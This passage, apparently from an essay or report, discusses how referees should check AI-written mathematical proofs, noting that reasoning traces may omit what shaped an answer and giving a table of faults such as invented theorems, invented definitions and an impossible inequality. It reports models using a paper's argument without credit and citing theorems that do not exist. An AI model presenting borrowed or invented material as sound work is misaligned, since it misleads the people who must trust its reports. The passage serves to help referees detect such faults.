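A reasoning trace that contains no doubts is weak evidence that the proof is sound. The model generates the trace the same way it generates the proof, one piece of text at a time, and the trace may omit things that influenced the answer. In Problem 2 of the second batch, several solutions followed a paper by Richard Schwartz so closely that they used the same labels, B, T, D and H, without crediting him for the argument. The referees of Problem 1 suspected that two solutions had drawn on earlier work by Dan Turetsky, but they could not tell from the proofs. A mention of his paper in the trace would have confirmed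 their suspicion, but the lack of one would not have ruled it out, since the model could have learned the method in training.

Reasoning traces are also too long to referee. The UCLA harness generated about 2 million tokens per problem in the second batch, counting its reasoning. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is perhaps 1.5 million words, or 100 hours of reading at ordinary speed, for a solution of at most 12 pages. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated about 47,000 tokens per problem, and as many of its solutions passed as the harness's. For its October manuscripts, OpenAI published the agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the problems, according to Hindustan Times, and Fakti.bg describes this material as summaries.

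A referee should judge the finished proof by itself, without relying on the model's reasoning trace. The trace is useful for deciding where to read slowly, for instance by searching it for a lemma that the model tried and failed to prove several times. If the trace contains a good reason for a step and the proof does not, the reason has to be added to the proof before a referee can count it.

### Checks for an AI-written proof

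The right check would have quickly exposed some of the faults that the First Proof referees and the readers of OpenAI's manuscripts found.

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented theorem | ChatGPT, Problem 4 | Open the cited paper at the place given |
| Cited theorem too weak | ChatGPT, Problem 5 | Compare its exact wording with what the step needs |
| Invented definition | Momus, Problem 10 | Look up the definition in a standard source |
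| Impossible inequality | Momus, Problem 4 | Double every length and see how each side changes |
| Unproved lemma that would settle an open problem | ChatGPT, Problem 3 | Ask what else the lemma would imply |
| Crucial step missing | ChatGPT, Problem 8 | Look for the place where the detail runs out |
| Wrong sign | OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts | Redo the calculation, or test it with numbers |

Some of these errors take little effort to catch, such as the inequality in Problem 4. Multiplying every length in the problem by c multiplies one side of the inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. No fixed inequality between the two sides can hold at every scale, so a referee can reject it without reading the argument that led to it.

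It makes sense to do the quick checks first. Suppose they take half an hour per solution and expose half of the 22 solutions that failed in the second batch. They would take about 20 hours for all 39 solutions. If a full review takes 12 hours, rejecting 11 solutions early would save 132 hours. The remaining 28 would still need a full review, and 11 of them should fail. Those 11 might include solutions like ChatGPT's for Problem 10, which had a coherent strategy but no proof of its central lemmas.
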